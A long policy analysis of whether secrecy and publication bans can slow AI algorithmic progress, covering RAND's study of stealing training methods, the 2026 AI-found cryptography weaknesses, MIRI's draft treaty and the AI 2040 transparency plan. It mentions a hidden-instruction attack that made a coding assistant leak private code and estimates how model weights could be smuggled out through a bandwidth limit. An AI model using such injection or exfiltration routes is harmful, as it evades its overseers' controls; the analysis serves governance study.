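Both interpretations can be true, because they concern different risks. Chinese developers have mostly stayed behind, which is what we would expect if computing power decides who leads. But they have also kept matching what American models could do some months earlier, in R1's case with perhaps a tenth of the computing. That is enough to worry a regime that fears developers reaching a fixed level of capability.

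The lag also puts a rough upper limit on how long secrecy has delayed strong competitors. American companies had largely stopped publishing their best methods by 2023, yet Chinese models were only seven months behind on average. Part of that delay came from having fewer chips, so secrecy about methods must account for less than seven months. This limit applies to large companies with thousands of chips and excellent researchers, which could copy the outputs of American models and sometimes hire people who knew the methods. Secrecy might delay a small hidden group for longer, as secrecy about the centrifuge probably did for countries with little industry.

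### Chinese methods in American laboratories

Chinese laboratories now publish methods that others use. Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* called R1's release a turning point in research on reasoning models, because DeepSeek explained its training and let anyone build on the model. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* quotes Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed the R1 paper for *Nature*, as saying that "DeepSeek basically showed its hand". By September 2025, Gibney reports, other researchers were trying to apply the method to existing models and to subjects beyond mathematics and coding.

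The leading American companies don't publish what they use, so it's harder to tell how much they have gained. Epoch AI argues that these companies can copy Chinese work at least as easily as Chinese companies can copy theirs, especially when the models are open, and notes that they still follow the academic literature. If so, DeepSeek's papers may have helped companies with ten times as many chips get more out of each one. Other American businesses use Chinese models directly. The House Homeland Security Committee investigated Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as part of its inquiry into why American companies were adopting them.

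If an American regime stopped its own researchers from publishing, an evader could therefore still get plenty of recent methods from China, just as French chemists could publish their reprocessing work while the American version was still secret. The restriction would also give Chinese companies a reason to publish less in return, though some may do so anyway. Epoch AI sees signs that Alibaba is moving toward closed models, and the committee says Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models.

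## Keeping AI methods secret: what laboratories withhold and how it leaks

The leading American AI companies began withholding their best methods for commercial reasons, before any safety regime asked them to. Their experience helps us estimate how long a rule against publication could keep a method from someone evading the regime.

### What the companies publish

In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early version of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its behavior and later helped turn language models into useful chatbots. But when OpenAI reported on GPT-4 in 2023, it gave test results and withheld the model's size, design, training data and training method, citing both competition and safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had also introduced stricter review of papers and a six-month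 delay for those on generative AI that it considered strategic. That delay is close to the seven months by which Chinese models trailed American ones on average, so a strong competitor might have caught up by the time a delayed paper appeared.

Within a week in 2026, Anthropic published some cryptography results and withheld others. On November 30 it published AI-discovered results on lattice cryptography, a type of mathematics behind some of the newest encryption. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) explains that the new attack would need an astronomically large quantum computer to threaten systems now in use. On December 5 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had found weaknesses in encryption that people rely on today but would not publish their methods.

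### Why a method is harder to guard than a model

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research organization RAND, examines what it would take to keep AI methods from being stolen. The researchers consulted 20 experts, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten through written worksheets, and interviewed eight experts at greater length. The experts rated how feasible each kind of attack would be for weaker and stronger attackers, and how well various defenses would work. The researchers compared the two sets of ratings to find where the proposed defenses were too weak or stricter than necessary.

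These ratings are informed opinions, not counts of real thefts. Most of the experts worked in security, and only one listed AI research as a specialty, so the group probably knew more about attacks than about how much the defenses would slow research.

The RAND team identified 44 ways to steal a method, ranging from hacking and stolen passwords to bribery, break-ins and tampering with suppliers. It took 38 of them from an earlier RAND report on model weights. The other six arise mostly because people can see a method on a screen or talk about it. For example, a former employee remembers what he worked on, and a spy at a conference can steer a friendly conversation toward the method. The experts worried most about attacks on people. They also thought even an amateur could exploit some common mistakes, such as exposed passwords and badly configured systems.

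A company can keep a model's weights on a few servers and forbid anyone to copy them to a laptop, but it can't confine a method that engineers need for their work, because the method is also in their code, documents, messages and memories. A method may also take only a few sentences to explain, while a large model's weights are an enormous file. Workshop participants said an idea as important as the one behind the transformer could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A complicated training system with tens of thousands of lines of code is harder to steal, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable a method is and how easy it is to protect.

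A thief can use stolen weights immediately, but needs chips, data and good engineers to use a stolen training method. The method can, however, improve every model the thief trains afterward. The RAND team singles out methods applied after pre-training, which a small group can use on a downloaded model. A thief without enough chips could also sell the method to someone who has them.

### What each security level requires

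RAND defined five security levels, each meant to stop a stronger attacker than the level below it. Each level includes the measures of the lower levels and builds on the protection RAND recommends for model weights.

| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One amateur with several days and $1,000 | Monitoring of important computers and the network for intruders |
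| 2 | One professional with several weeks and $10,000 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it, encrypted devices, exit procedures for departing staff |
| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and $1 million, or an insider | Formal compartments, screening of new hires, monitoring for unusual behavior, no personal devices for AI research |
| 4 | 100 people with a year, $10 million and a state's support | Isolated networks, two-person access to the most sensitive methods, review of publications, strict rules on foreign travel |
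| 5 | 1,000 people with years, $1 billion and a state's support | Government clearances or similar vetting, no remote work, further travel restrictions, living quarters on site |

Many companies probably meet the first two levels already. The third resembles what defense contractors do, and staff would begin to notice the restrictions. The fourth and fifth would change how a company works, and even the fifth is only a plausible defense against a leading intelligence service's highest-priority operations.

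Much of the burden comes from compartments, which limit each person to part of what the company knows. At level 2, staff informally share information only with the teams that need it. Level 3 adds lists of authorized people and separate confidentiality agreements, and level 4 adds encryption between compartments, so that a spy who gets hired can reach only one of them. At level 5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. That is a severe restriction in AI research, where people often need to combine ideas from several areas.

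Vetting also becomes more intrusive at the higher levels. Level 4 requires staff to report certain relationships, take mandatory vacations so that colleagues can spot irregularities, and submit to checks when they leave secure workspaces. They may work remotely only from approved locations. Level 5 confines all work on the protected methods to approved secure sites. Building those sites and clearing the staff could take years, and a company might need government help.

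The experts largely agreed on the lower security levels. At the higher ones, some with cybersecurity backgrounds doubted that soundproof rooms and shielding against radio signals were worth the money, while those from intelligence agencies mostly considered them essential. Both sides generally accepted that the threat was real and that strict security would be expensive, but they disagreed about whether a particular company's secrets justified the cost.

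To keep restricted techniques from a hostile state, a regime would need something like level 4 or 5 at every company that knew one. If developers also had to disclose their methods to inspectors, the inspectors' offices would need the same protection. Vetting doesn't catch everyone, as Klaus Fuchs showed at Los Alamos. Level 3 might be enough against a small group with no state behind it, unless a better-equipped thief stole the method and passed it on.

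### How methods have leaked

There is little public evidence of leaks. A company whose method leaks may never find out, and a competitor that learns one from a new employee has no reason to announce it. Most cases that reach court involve copied files, which leave a trail, rather than what employees remember.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2025 indictment of a Chinese national who worked for Google. Prosecutors accused him of uploading the company's confidential technical information and leaving to start his own company. The files mainly concerned the chips and software in Google's AI data centers, so the case is better evidence that insiders can remove documents than that training methods have reached China. In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, accusing him of taking secrets about its Grok chatbot before accepting a job at OpenAI.

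Staff can also carry methods to a new employer without copying anything. In the summer of 2025 Meta hired several researchers who had worked on OpenAI's reasoning models. Such researchers aren't allowed to disclose their old employer's secrets, but they can't easily forget which experiments failed, and knowing that can save a competitor months. California, where many AI companies are based, generally doesn't enforce contracts that stop people from joining a competitor.

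Confidentiality agreements are still enforceable, but staff may resist contracts that go much further. In November 2026, Google DeepMind employees objected to clauses that banned them for life from criticizing the company, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind*. Google replied that it did not apply the ban to former employees and had already changed the contracts of new employees. The dispute was about criticism, not technical secrets, but a regime that required lifelong silence about restricted techniques might meet similar resistance.

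AI coding assistants can also leak methods inside a company. An assistant that can search all of the company's code may show an engineer part of a project he isn't cleared to see. In 2025 researchers showed that an attacker could use hidden instructions to make GitHub's assistant reveal code from private projects. Level 4 therefore bans coding assistants that run on outside computers, which would be a sacrifice for companies that depend on them.

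The time a competitor takes to match a new model roughly measures how long secrecy lasts. But an interval such as the four months from the o1 preview to R1 doesn't show whether the method leaked or the competitor found it independently. AI 2040 gives percentages for leakage, but nobody has measured how often unpublished methods leak.

### The cryptography findings of 2026

The decision that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on December 5 is the most recent example of how companies handle a discovery they consider dangerous. In a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), they said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses had always been there because they were in the underlying mathematics, and the companies said they posed no immediate threat to the public.

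The AI companies told the US government first. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that, in private talks since the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and helps protect American ones, that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics relevant to breaking encryption. According to VandeHei, the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

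The public heard about this on December 2, when the NSA urged operators of sensitive government systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Three days later, the companies confirmed that the warning referred to their findings. They said they had reported the weaknesses promptly, but they withheld the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders can't check that claim.

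Meanwhile, the NSA had reportedly asked the companies to stop looking. VandeHei wrote on December 6 that it was unclear whether all of them had complied. A Reuters story, published by The Jerusalem Post as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, cited two unnamed people who said all three had complied. One of them said Anthropic had been in a holding pattern since October, and both said Google's work had practically stopped in November.

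Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work. A pause limits that risk because undiscovered results can't be stolen. But it keeps the companies from finding other weaknesses, and it doesn't affect researchers elsewhere.

The NSA was also considering longer-lasting rules. According to the Reuters story, it might require security clearances for sensitive cryptography research, ask to see important findings first, and limit what customers could do with commercial models. Reuters couldn't determine whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make such decisions about what he called a "huge national security issue".

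The NSA's proposal would depend on trusting whoever sees the findings first, as would a regime that has developers disclose restricted techniques to inspectors. The NSA has an interest both in fixing weaknesses that threaten Americans and in using weaknesses that foreign governments haven't fixed. An AI inspectorate run by one government could have the same conflict if that government was also trying to build better models than its rivals.

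### Goldwasser's case against slowing research

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, published her article the day before the joint statement. She supports careful disclosure, especially when engineers need time to assess a discovery and repair affected systems, but argues that governments shouldn't slow the research itself. Encryption has earned trust because experts have publicly tried to break it for decades, and nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few companies. Goldwasser co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, according to a disclosure in the article.

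Anthropic and OpenAI cited her in their statement for the point that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. They didn't mention that they had reportedly paused such research themselves.

Goldwasser is persuasive about prevention, but a pause might still cause a useful delay if the companies that paused were well ahead of everyone else. Her argument for continuing is strongest in cryptography because defenders can act on what they learn. The newer standards use different mathematics that doesn't share the weaknesses, and the two companies plan to finish moving their own systems to them in the first half of 2027. Withholding the methods until most systems have moved would therefore serve a definite purpose. A method for training AI with less computing has no comparable fix. The regime could lower its limits on computing, but publishing the method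 might help evaders indefinitely.

### What the announcement revealed

The companies named no vulnerable algorithm, but they revealed that some widely used encryption has mathematical weaknesses, that current AI models can help find them, and that two teams had done so independently. They also narrowed the search by ruling out the post-quantum standards. Other governments learned from the announcement that an effort of this kind could succeed, as they had learned from the bombing of Hiroshima that an atomic bomb could be built.

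Some of this was unavoidable, since the companies couldn't persuade others to replace their encryption without giving a reason. But officials' warnings were too vague for outsiders to judge the danger. On December 2, three agencies, including the NSA, found no immediate and widespread threat, while a separate NSA notice that day called the discoveries "a significant threat". The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. Bitcoin owners couldn't tell whether the findings affected the mathematics that protects their money, and bitcoin's price fell sharply after the warning. A regime that published only redacted accounts of restricted techniques could cause similar confusion.

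The methods have apparently stayed secret so far, but The Information and The New York Times both reported the pause before the joint statement appeared.

### Rediscovery by AI

AI may shorten the useful life of a secret even if nobody leaks it. Before AI did much of the work of finding software flaws, they could stay hidden for years. A 2017 RAND study, cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, found that an average of 6.9 years passed between a flaw's discovery by someone who planned to exploit it and its public disclosure by an outsider. By contrast, Anthropic and OpenAI both found weaknesses in cryptography within a few months of each other. They haven't said whether the weaknesses were the same, so this may not be a case of rediscovery, but it does suggest that companies with similar models can make similar discoveries at about the same time.

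If a discovery depends mainly on how good the model is, the gap between developers is a rough guide to how long the discovery will stay exclusive. The best Chinese models are four to eight months behind, so a Chinese developer might find such weaknesses around the time Anthropic and OpenAI finish replacing their own encryption, and before slower organizations have replaced theirs. The delay could be longer, because Kimi K3 lagged further behind in hacking and the search may take more computing power than a Chinese developer can spare.

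AI would probably help an evader more with finding ideas for training methods than with testing them. Barnett found that the original experiments behind many important methods were small, so much of the difficulty must have been in thinking of the methods. An evader could have a downloaded model propose and test ideas around the clock on hidden chips. But the evader would still need a lot of computing to learn which ideas work in large training runs, and chips used for experiments aren't available for training.

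A company that withholds a discovery made with AI also has to stop customers from using the same model to find it again. Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to their findings, and they are adding safeguards so that their models won't help people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Similar safeguards for restricted training techniques would be harder to design, since someone evading the rules and an ordinary customer would make much the same request to speed up a training program. Such safeguards also wouldn't apply to anyone running a downloaded model on their own chips.

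## A draft treaty that would ban publication

A method that a company keeps secret can still leak through a spy or a departing engineer. If everyone obeyed a ban on research, there would be no method to leak. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in November 2025 takes this approach. It is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, AI much smarter than people at every mental task, until researchers know how to do so safely, which the drafters think could take decades. The treaty would limit chips and research, and it would ban publication of the most dangerous research.

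The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council. A technical body would set the detailed rules, and either country could veto its decisions.

### The limits on training

The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24. A developer planning a run in that range would have to show the technical body the training code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run. The code could use only methods on a list of approved techniques, called the Whitelist. Developers would need no permission for runs below 10^22 FLOP.

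People could keep using models that existed before the treaty, but a separate limit would bar them from training those models further with more than 10^23 FLOP. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone could download the weights of many of them. By Epoch AI's estimates, the 10^23 limit would have ruled out the main reasoning stage of DeepSeek's R1, but not the later training on written examples of reasoning, which fell below even the 10^22 limit. A developer who had such examples could repeat that later stage without telling anyone.

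Members would have to bring every cluster of more than 16 H100s into monitored sites within 120 days. Sixteen H100s is about what a well-funded university laboratory has, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty. Owners could keep their chips and continue running existing models.

### What Article VIII forbids

Article VIII defines four kinds of Restricted Research:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise its capabilities toward superintelligence or "dramatically reduce the computational resources required";
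- methods for training AI across scattered sites, or for getting around the treaty's limits;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Chip research is on the list partly because efficient chips use less power, which makes a hidden data center harder to find. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal as long as it didn't advance general abilities.

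An earlier version was broader. Published as *Article VIII* on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, it restricted any improvement in the capabilities or efficiency of leading models, and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. The November version leaves more of the harmless research unrestricted, but it requires someone to judge how large an effect a project will have before the work is done.

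The technical body would sort Restricted Research into Controlled and Banned. Researchers could continue Controlled work, but their governments would have to monitor it and make it available to the technical body for review. Banned work would have to stop, and members could not fund, host, supervise, teach, publish or otherwise help with it. The list is long so that a company couldn't escape the ban by hiring someone in a second country to operate chips in a third.

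The draft doesn't settle which methods belong in which class, so it is unclear whether a paper on a restricted technique would be legal. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests reviewing Controlled work before publication, perhaps with software making the first check.

Publication is probably the easiest part of the ban to police. The drafters suggest governments start with publication and funding, because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. Inspectors can also read what people publish, as the IAEA does with nuclear science. Scher expects some rule-breakers would publish for ideological reasons. Researchers who broke the ban without publishing would be much harder to catch.

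### Interviews, job records and auditors

Article IX would require each country to have an agency that explains the rules to researchers in neighboring fields and punishes violations. It would also give anyone who discovered a banned method by accident a secure way to report it. The technical body could arrange interviews with people who used to do restricted research, keep track of where they work, and place auditors in organizations whose legal work resembles it. American and Chinese officials would conduct the interviews, and each researcher's own government could supervise them to prevent misconduct.

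How intrusive this would be depends on how many people matter. Scher and colleagues give estimates for several groups.

| Group | Estimated size |
|---|---|
| People critical to building the leading models | Hundreds |
| Technical staff of the top AI companies | About 5,000 |
| People who attend the top AI conferences | About 70,000 |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | About 1 million |
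| People with at least basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions |

The drafters got the figure of 5,000 by adding up the 2,708 contributors named in six companies' model reports and allowing for companies that don't name theirs. They based the figure of hundreds partly on a remark by David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget to build a leading model.

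Two governments could plausibly interview 5,000 people, and perhaps 70,000. But the small estimates cover only people who can build the best models at the leading companies. An evader mostly wants to build an existing kind of model with less computing power, and many more people may be able to help with that.

The drafters would also offer incentives. They cite the International Science and Technology Center, set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs so they wouldn't sell their skills elsewhere.

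### Why limiting chips would not be enough

The drafters say that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" and give three reasons for making an exception. One is that steady progress would eventually make home computers dangerous. They doubt that inspectors could monitor home computers and think that doing so would be wrong in any case.

Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer's 7.2-fold saving equaled nearly two years of progress at 3× a year. A regime can lower its limits to keep up with steady progress, but a jump might come with little warning. Finally, someone might develop a kind of AI that needs far fewer chips than deep learning, the approach behind today's models. People learn from much less data than these models do, which the drafters take as evidence that more efficient methods exist.

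The argument from steady progress has the most evidence, although the rate is disputed. Human learning shows that more efficient methods are possible, but not that researchers are close to finding them. The transformer is also an imperfect example of a jump without warning, because other researchers took a while to discover how good the published design was. A regime that followed the literature would have had some notice.

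Scher guesses that making frontier research illegal would cut the effort put into it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If effort fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, an improvement that used to take one year would take ten. The computing needed for a given capability would then fall by about 10% a year instead of by two-thirds. After two years, the evader with 16 H100s would still need about 19 months to match a model that originally took 10^24 FLOP to train, compared with 81 days if progress had continued at 3× a year.

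This probably overstates how much the ban would slow progress. The people who kept working would choose the most promising ideas, so a tenth of the effort might produce more than a tenth of the progress. Scher calls his estimate speculative and says it depends on whether researchers believe the government will enforce the law.

### Which mistakes governments could undo

In his August 2026 review, Barnett, who helped draft the treaty, gave another reason to act early. He listed fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rated how hard each would be to reverse. He rated five almost impossible to reverse: continued algorithmic progress, new kinds of AI, and three that involve developing or releasing dangerous models. He rated the failure of research restrictions only "difficult" to reverse. A government might repair a failing ban, but it couldn't take back the methods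 people had found in the meantime.

He also rated better methods for training on scattered chips as difficult to reverse, even though nobody can unpublish those either. The difference may be that governments have several possible responses to these methods, such as limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. They can respond to a general gain in efficiency only by lowering their limits and looking for ever smaller clusters.

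These ratings are Barnett's own judgments, and he has an interest in the treaty. But the nuclear record supports him on algorithms, since Zippe's centrifuge reports were still circulating decades after governments classified later work. Barnett concludes that governments should be cautious because nobody will know when they are about to pass a point of no return.

Publication can't be undone, which is a good reason to delay it when a method looks dangerous. But harmless methods can't be unpublished either, so the same argument applies to them and could produce the ratchet effect that the National Academies saw among nuclear reviewers.

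### Telling researchers what is forbidden

Researchers can't obey a ban unless they know what it covers. But a precise list of banned methods would show evaders which ones the authorities think work, much as Manley found that an exact definition of nuclear secrets revealed some of them. A vague list would reveal less, but honest researchers would have to guess what it covers and prosecutors would struggle to prove a violation.

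Article VIII reveals little because it mostly describes results rather than methods. It does single out training across scattered sites as a threat to monitoring, but Barnett points out that leading companies already publish research on that.

The vagueness is a bigger problem. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* argues that bans on artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across all mental tasks) need clear thresholds, because the law has to act before the harm occurs and companies can exploit unclear definitions. It argues that nuclear treaties succeeded by banning concrete steps toward a weapon.

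The draft meets this standard for training. It treats any unauthorized run above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended. It has no equivalent numerical limit for research, because nobody knows how much computing a method will save until someone tests it. Some methods would also be hard to classify. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback was safety research, but it also helped produce useful chatbots.

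The Whitelist is the drafters' best answer to this problem. A list of permitted methods reveals less than a list of forbidden ones because it omits new methods, and inspectors can reject a training run that uses one without explaining what the method does. The Whitelist would also stop a secret project from inventing a method on a few hidden chips and then using it in a large monitored data center.

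But an expert could compare the Whitelist with the published literature. If the Whitelist left out a well-known method, the omission would mark that method as worth trying. Researchers could also ask the technical body whether a project was allowed, and would learn something if told it was Banned.

The Whitelist also applies only to training runs above 10^22 FLOP. The research ban covers smaller experiments too, but nobody would check them in advance. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of eight H100s, which was enough for about half the methods in Barnett's earlier study.

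Scher's paper leaves open which research a treaty should restrict, so it doesn't resolve the problem of the list. He acknowledges that his catalog of 28 ways to check compliance could guide evaders, but thinks the extra risk is small compared with the benefit of detailed proposals to discuss.

### Countries that don't sign

A country outside the treaty could continue the research and publish the results. The drafters' group, the MIRI Technical Governance Team, addressed this objection in November 2025. It accepts that a few researchers who moved abroad could give a foreign program a large boost. It also accepts that progress there could eventually cancel out treaty members' advantage in chips, but thinks this would take many years because the country would have so few chips for research.

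If methods improve 3× a year, they would make up for a hundredfold shortage of chips in a little over four years, and at 10× a year in two. A small national program would progress more slowly than the whole field does today, so catching up could take "many years", but that isn't a safe assumption when so many past methods took little computing to develop. The members' own chips would also protect them less than it seems, since the treaty would stop members from using them to train a stronger model in response.

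The team's main reply is that members could put pressure on outsiders by refusing to sell them chips, banning imports of their AI services and offering computing power to countries that joined. The ban on helping with Banned Research would apply to members' citizens abroad, so a researcher who moved to escape it would risk arrest. If everything else failed, Article XII would let members sabotage or bomb a project that was heading toward superintelligence.

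Control over chip sales is the strongest part of this plan, because so few companies can make advanced chips. Pressure would work less well against publication. A foreign government could easily post a method online, where an evader in a member country could read it. Members could threaten sanctions, but they would have to decide whether a scientific paper justified them.

### Secret research by members

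The treaty's members might also cheat. Barnett notes that a government unwilling to open its military data centers may be equally unwilling to open its classified research programs. This would cause trouble even if no such programs existed, because rivals would need proof that they didn't.

The draft allows inspections of suspicious sites within 24 hours of a decision by the Executive Council. But the council has to agree unanimously, and its first two members are the countries most able to run a secret program, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Scher points to the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an accused country can't refuse an inspection requested by another member. No country has ever requested one, so nobody knows how well the rule would work between rivals.

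The drafters rely instead on each country's own spies and on informants. The treaty would protect informants from retaliation and offer them asylum. Scher also rates informants and intelligence work as the best ways to find secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has paid more than $2 billion since 2010 to people who reported financial crimes, which shows that rewards can bring in information. Still, foreign agencies missed Iraq's enrichment program even though it had 20,000 workers, and a secret AI research team could be far smaller.

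A secret project might need hardly any people. The 2025 draft treaty let people keep running existing models because those models didn't seem able to speed up the research much. By June 2026, Scher expected AI to be doing a substantial share of the research, perhaps all of it, by the time any treaty took effect. A secret project would then need hidden chips and a copy of a capable model. Interviews and job records wouldn't find it, because there would be few researchers to interview or track.

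Scher would have software read what people ask models to do in monitored data centers and flag restricted research. This could work in declared facilities, and monitoring machines raises fewer legal objections than monitoring people. But running a model takes few chips, so the method would give real confidence only if it covered nearly all chips. He considers secret data centers the hardest problem.

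### Who would check the regulator

Outside scientists would struggle to judge whether the technical body was banning the right things, because they couldn't legally repeat the banned experiments or publish a criticism that explained them. The body would test models to see whether methods were improving despite the ban, but the details would be secret by default. Its director could release them only if doing so might reduce the chance of human extinction.

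Other governments could see some of the process because every member would have a representative in the division that classifies research. Emergency changes would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved them, and members would hold a general review every three years. But the United States and China would control the important decisions, and the draft provides no independent court where a researcher could appeal a ban. The public might find it as hard to judge the policy as Americans did when their government hid the evidence that plutonium from power reactors could be used in weapons.

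The monitoring has drawn criticism on civil liberties grounds. *Escaping the AI Safety Dystopia* (2025) called an earlier paper by three of the drafters an "unsettlingly authoritarian roadmap", objecting to compulsory surveillance in chips, centralized data centers and enforced limits on algorithms. It warned that central control could invite corruption and abuse, and might do more harm than the dangers it was meant to prevent.

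Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is more dangerous, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. They add that the American government already conducts extensive surveillance and restricts nuclear publications, and that shared international control, narrow powers and transparency could limit abuse.

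This is a serious reply for readers who expect superintelligence soon. For other readers, the treaty would have definite drawbacks, and the harm it is meant to prevent may never happen. Two of the proposed safeguards also conflict with the rest of the plan. The regulator can't be fully transparent about methods it wants to hide, and its powers would have to widen as new kinds of AI appeared.

Scher concedes more in his later paper, warning that without safeguards, governments could use these tools for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. His 28 options include monitoring software on researchers' computers, workplaces where they can't bring their own phones, lie detectors and sting operations. He notes that scientists haven't shown lie detectors to be reliable for screening, but thinks even a weak signal could justify further investigation. That could be hard on an innocent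 researcher, especially since he thinks penalties could include prison.

A government could choose the milder tools, such as protection for informants, which Scher thinks carry little risk of abuse. But in the United States, a ban on publication would still raise the constitutional question that the *Progressive* case did not settle.

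## A plan that would publish nearly all frontier AI research

MIRI's draft treaty would ban publishing the most dangerous AI research. AI 2040: Plan A, released on July 9, 2026, by a nonprofit research group, the AI Futures Project, would have the leading AI companies publish almost all their research, including new methods. Like the treaty, the plan depends on the United States and China agreeing to slow AI down, and the AI Futures Project shares MIRI's fear that superintelligence could kill everyone.

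The group had already written *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a race to build superintelligence ends in disaster. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) call their new scenario, *AI 2040*, a recommendation rather than a prediction. They put the chance of something like it happening at 5% to 20%, according to 80,000 Hours' interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

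In the scenario, the two countries make their deal in 2029, when AI systems are about to take over AI research. The team's main fear is an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI quickly builds a better one. To prevent this, the governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, track down the old ones and move them to data centers that both sides' auditors can inspect. Companies keep building better models, but slowly, and in the mid-2030s they stop at models about as good as the best human experts. They use these models to work out how to make smarter ones safe, and superintelligence arrives in 2040.

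### Four ways to handle discoveries

The team considered four rules for research under such a deal. It prefers total research transparency, which would let the public see nearly all of the leading developers' methods, code and experiments. Model weights, much of the training data and a few other things would stay secret.

Filtered transparency would put researchers and their computers inside guarded sites with American and Chinese auditors. The auditors would see enough to check compliance with the deal and judge safety. They would write reports for both governments to approve, and the public might get a redacted version. Researchers could still go home, and the team expects most leaks to come from what researchers remember.

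Algorithmic security would prevent the researchers and auditors from leaving the site or sending messages. Even the reports would stop, because someone might hide a copy of the weights in them. Finished models would still go to other data centers to serve customers, but outsiders would have to trust the auditors' judgment without seeing their evidence.

The last option, much like MIRI's, is to shut down research that needs a lot of computing power. The team assumes this would leave no new methods to leak, which is too optimistic if Barnett is right that many methods take little computing power to find.

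The table gives estimates for the three options that let research continue. The team made the estimates in the first column, which covers new methods. One member made the others, which cover all AI progress and the share of safety-relevant information that would reach the public.

| Option | New methods that leak | AI progress a covert project could use | Safety information the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
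| Total research transparency | 67% | 38% | 90% |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 24% | 40% |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 7% | 0% |

The plan uses "covert project" to mean secret AI development that breaks the deal. The estimates in the first column depend on what progress consists of, because a new model design is easy to pass on but a huge set of training data isn't. Much of the data would stay sealed even under total research transparency, so the estimate for full publication is 67% and not 100%. For the second column, the team member assumed that half of progress comes from methods and data and half from the computing spent on training, which a thief can benefit from only by stealing the weights. He guessed that a tenth of the weights would leak under total research transparency, and far less under the other two.

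The team calls the first column very rough and says its members aren't security experts. By these estimates, filtered transparency prevents less than a third of the leaks that full publication would cause. But the percentages ignore timing, so a method that reaches a covert project after three years counts the same as one it could read on the day of discovery, although delay is most of what secrecy can achieve. The team has asked security experts to forecast how quickly methods would leak. Without those forecasts, the 47% probably makes filtered transparency look less effective than it is.

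### Open research and sealed weights

Total research transparency depends on separating two kinds of data center. Inference sites run finished models for customers. They accept requests from anyone but release only checked answers from approved models. Companies train models and run experiments at research sites. Tech companies would still own these sites, which would sit side by side on shared campuses, and American and Chinese auditors would make sure that every company logged what it did.

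The logs would go into two databases inside the research site. One would be sealed and hold model weights, some of the training data and certain training settings. No person, including the company's own staff, could look inside it. The other would hold everything else, such as code, the instructions given to AI systems and the reasoning those systems wrote out. Outsiders couldn't browse this second database directly, but they could ask for specific items or have an AI read it and write a short report. Whatever left the site would go into a third database that everyone could read.

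The plan would limit outgoing data to about one megabyte a second to slow the theft of model weights. The limit would hardly affect the release of methods, since a megabyte holds about as much text as a long novel. People would bid for a share of that capacity, and the highest bidders would choose what came out, though everyone would get a copy. Members of the public could also buy computing time at the research sites and run their own experiments on half-trained models, with the same access as company researchers.

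At the full rate of one megabyte a second, a thief could copy out DeepSeek's V3 in about eight days. The model has 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 gigabytes if each needs one byte. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, says in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that an AI would need decades to send its own weights out over the network. Ten years at one megabyte a second comes to 315 terabytes, so a model that took even one decade to send would be about 470 times the size of V3. A thief couldn't use the whole connection unnoticed, because everything sent would appear in a public database, but hiding V3's weights in 1% of the traffic would take only about two years. The limit therefore helps mainly if models get much bigger or someone checks the outgoing data well, and the team describes it as one layer of defense.

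### Bad regulation or covert projects

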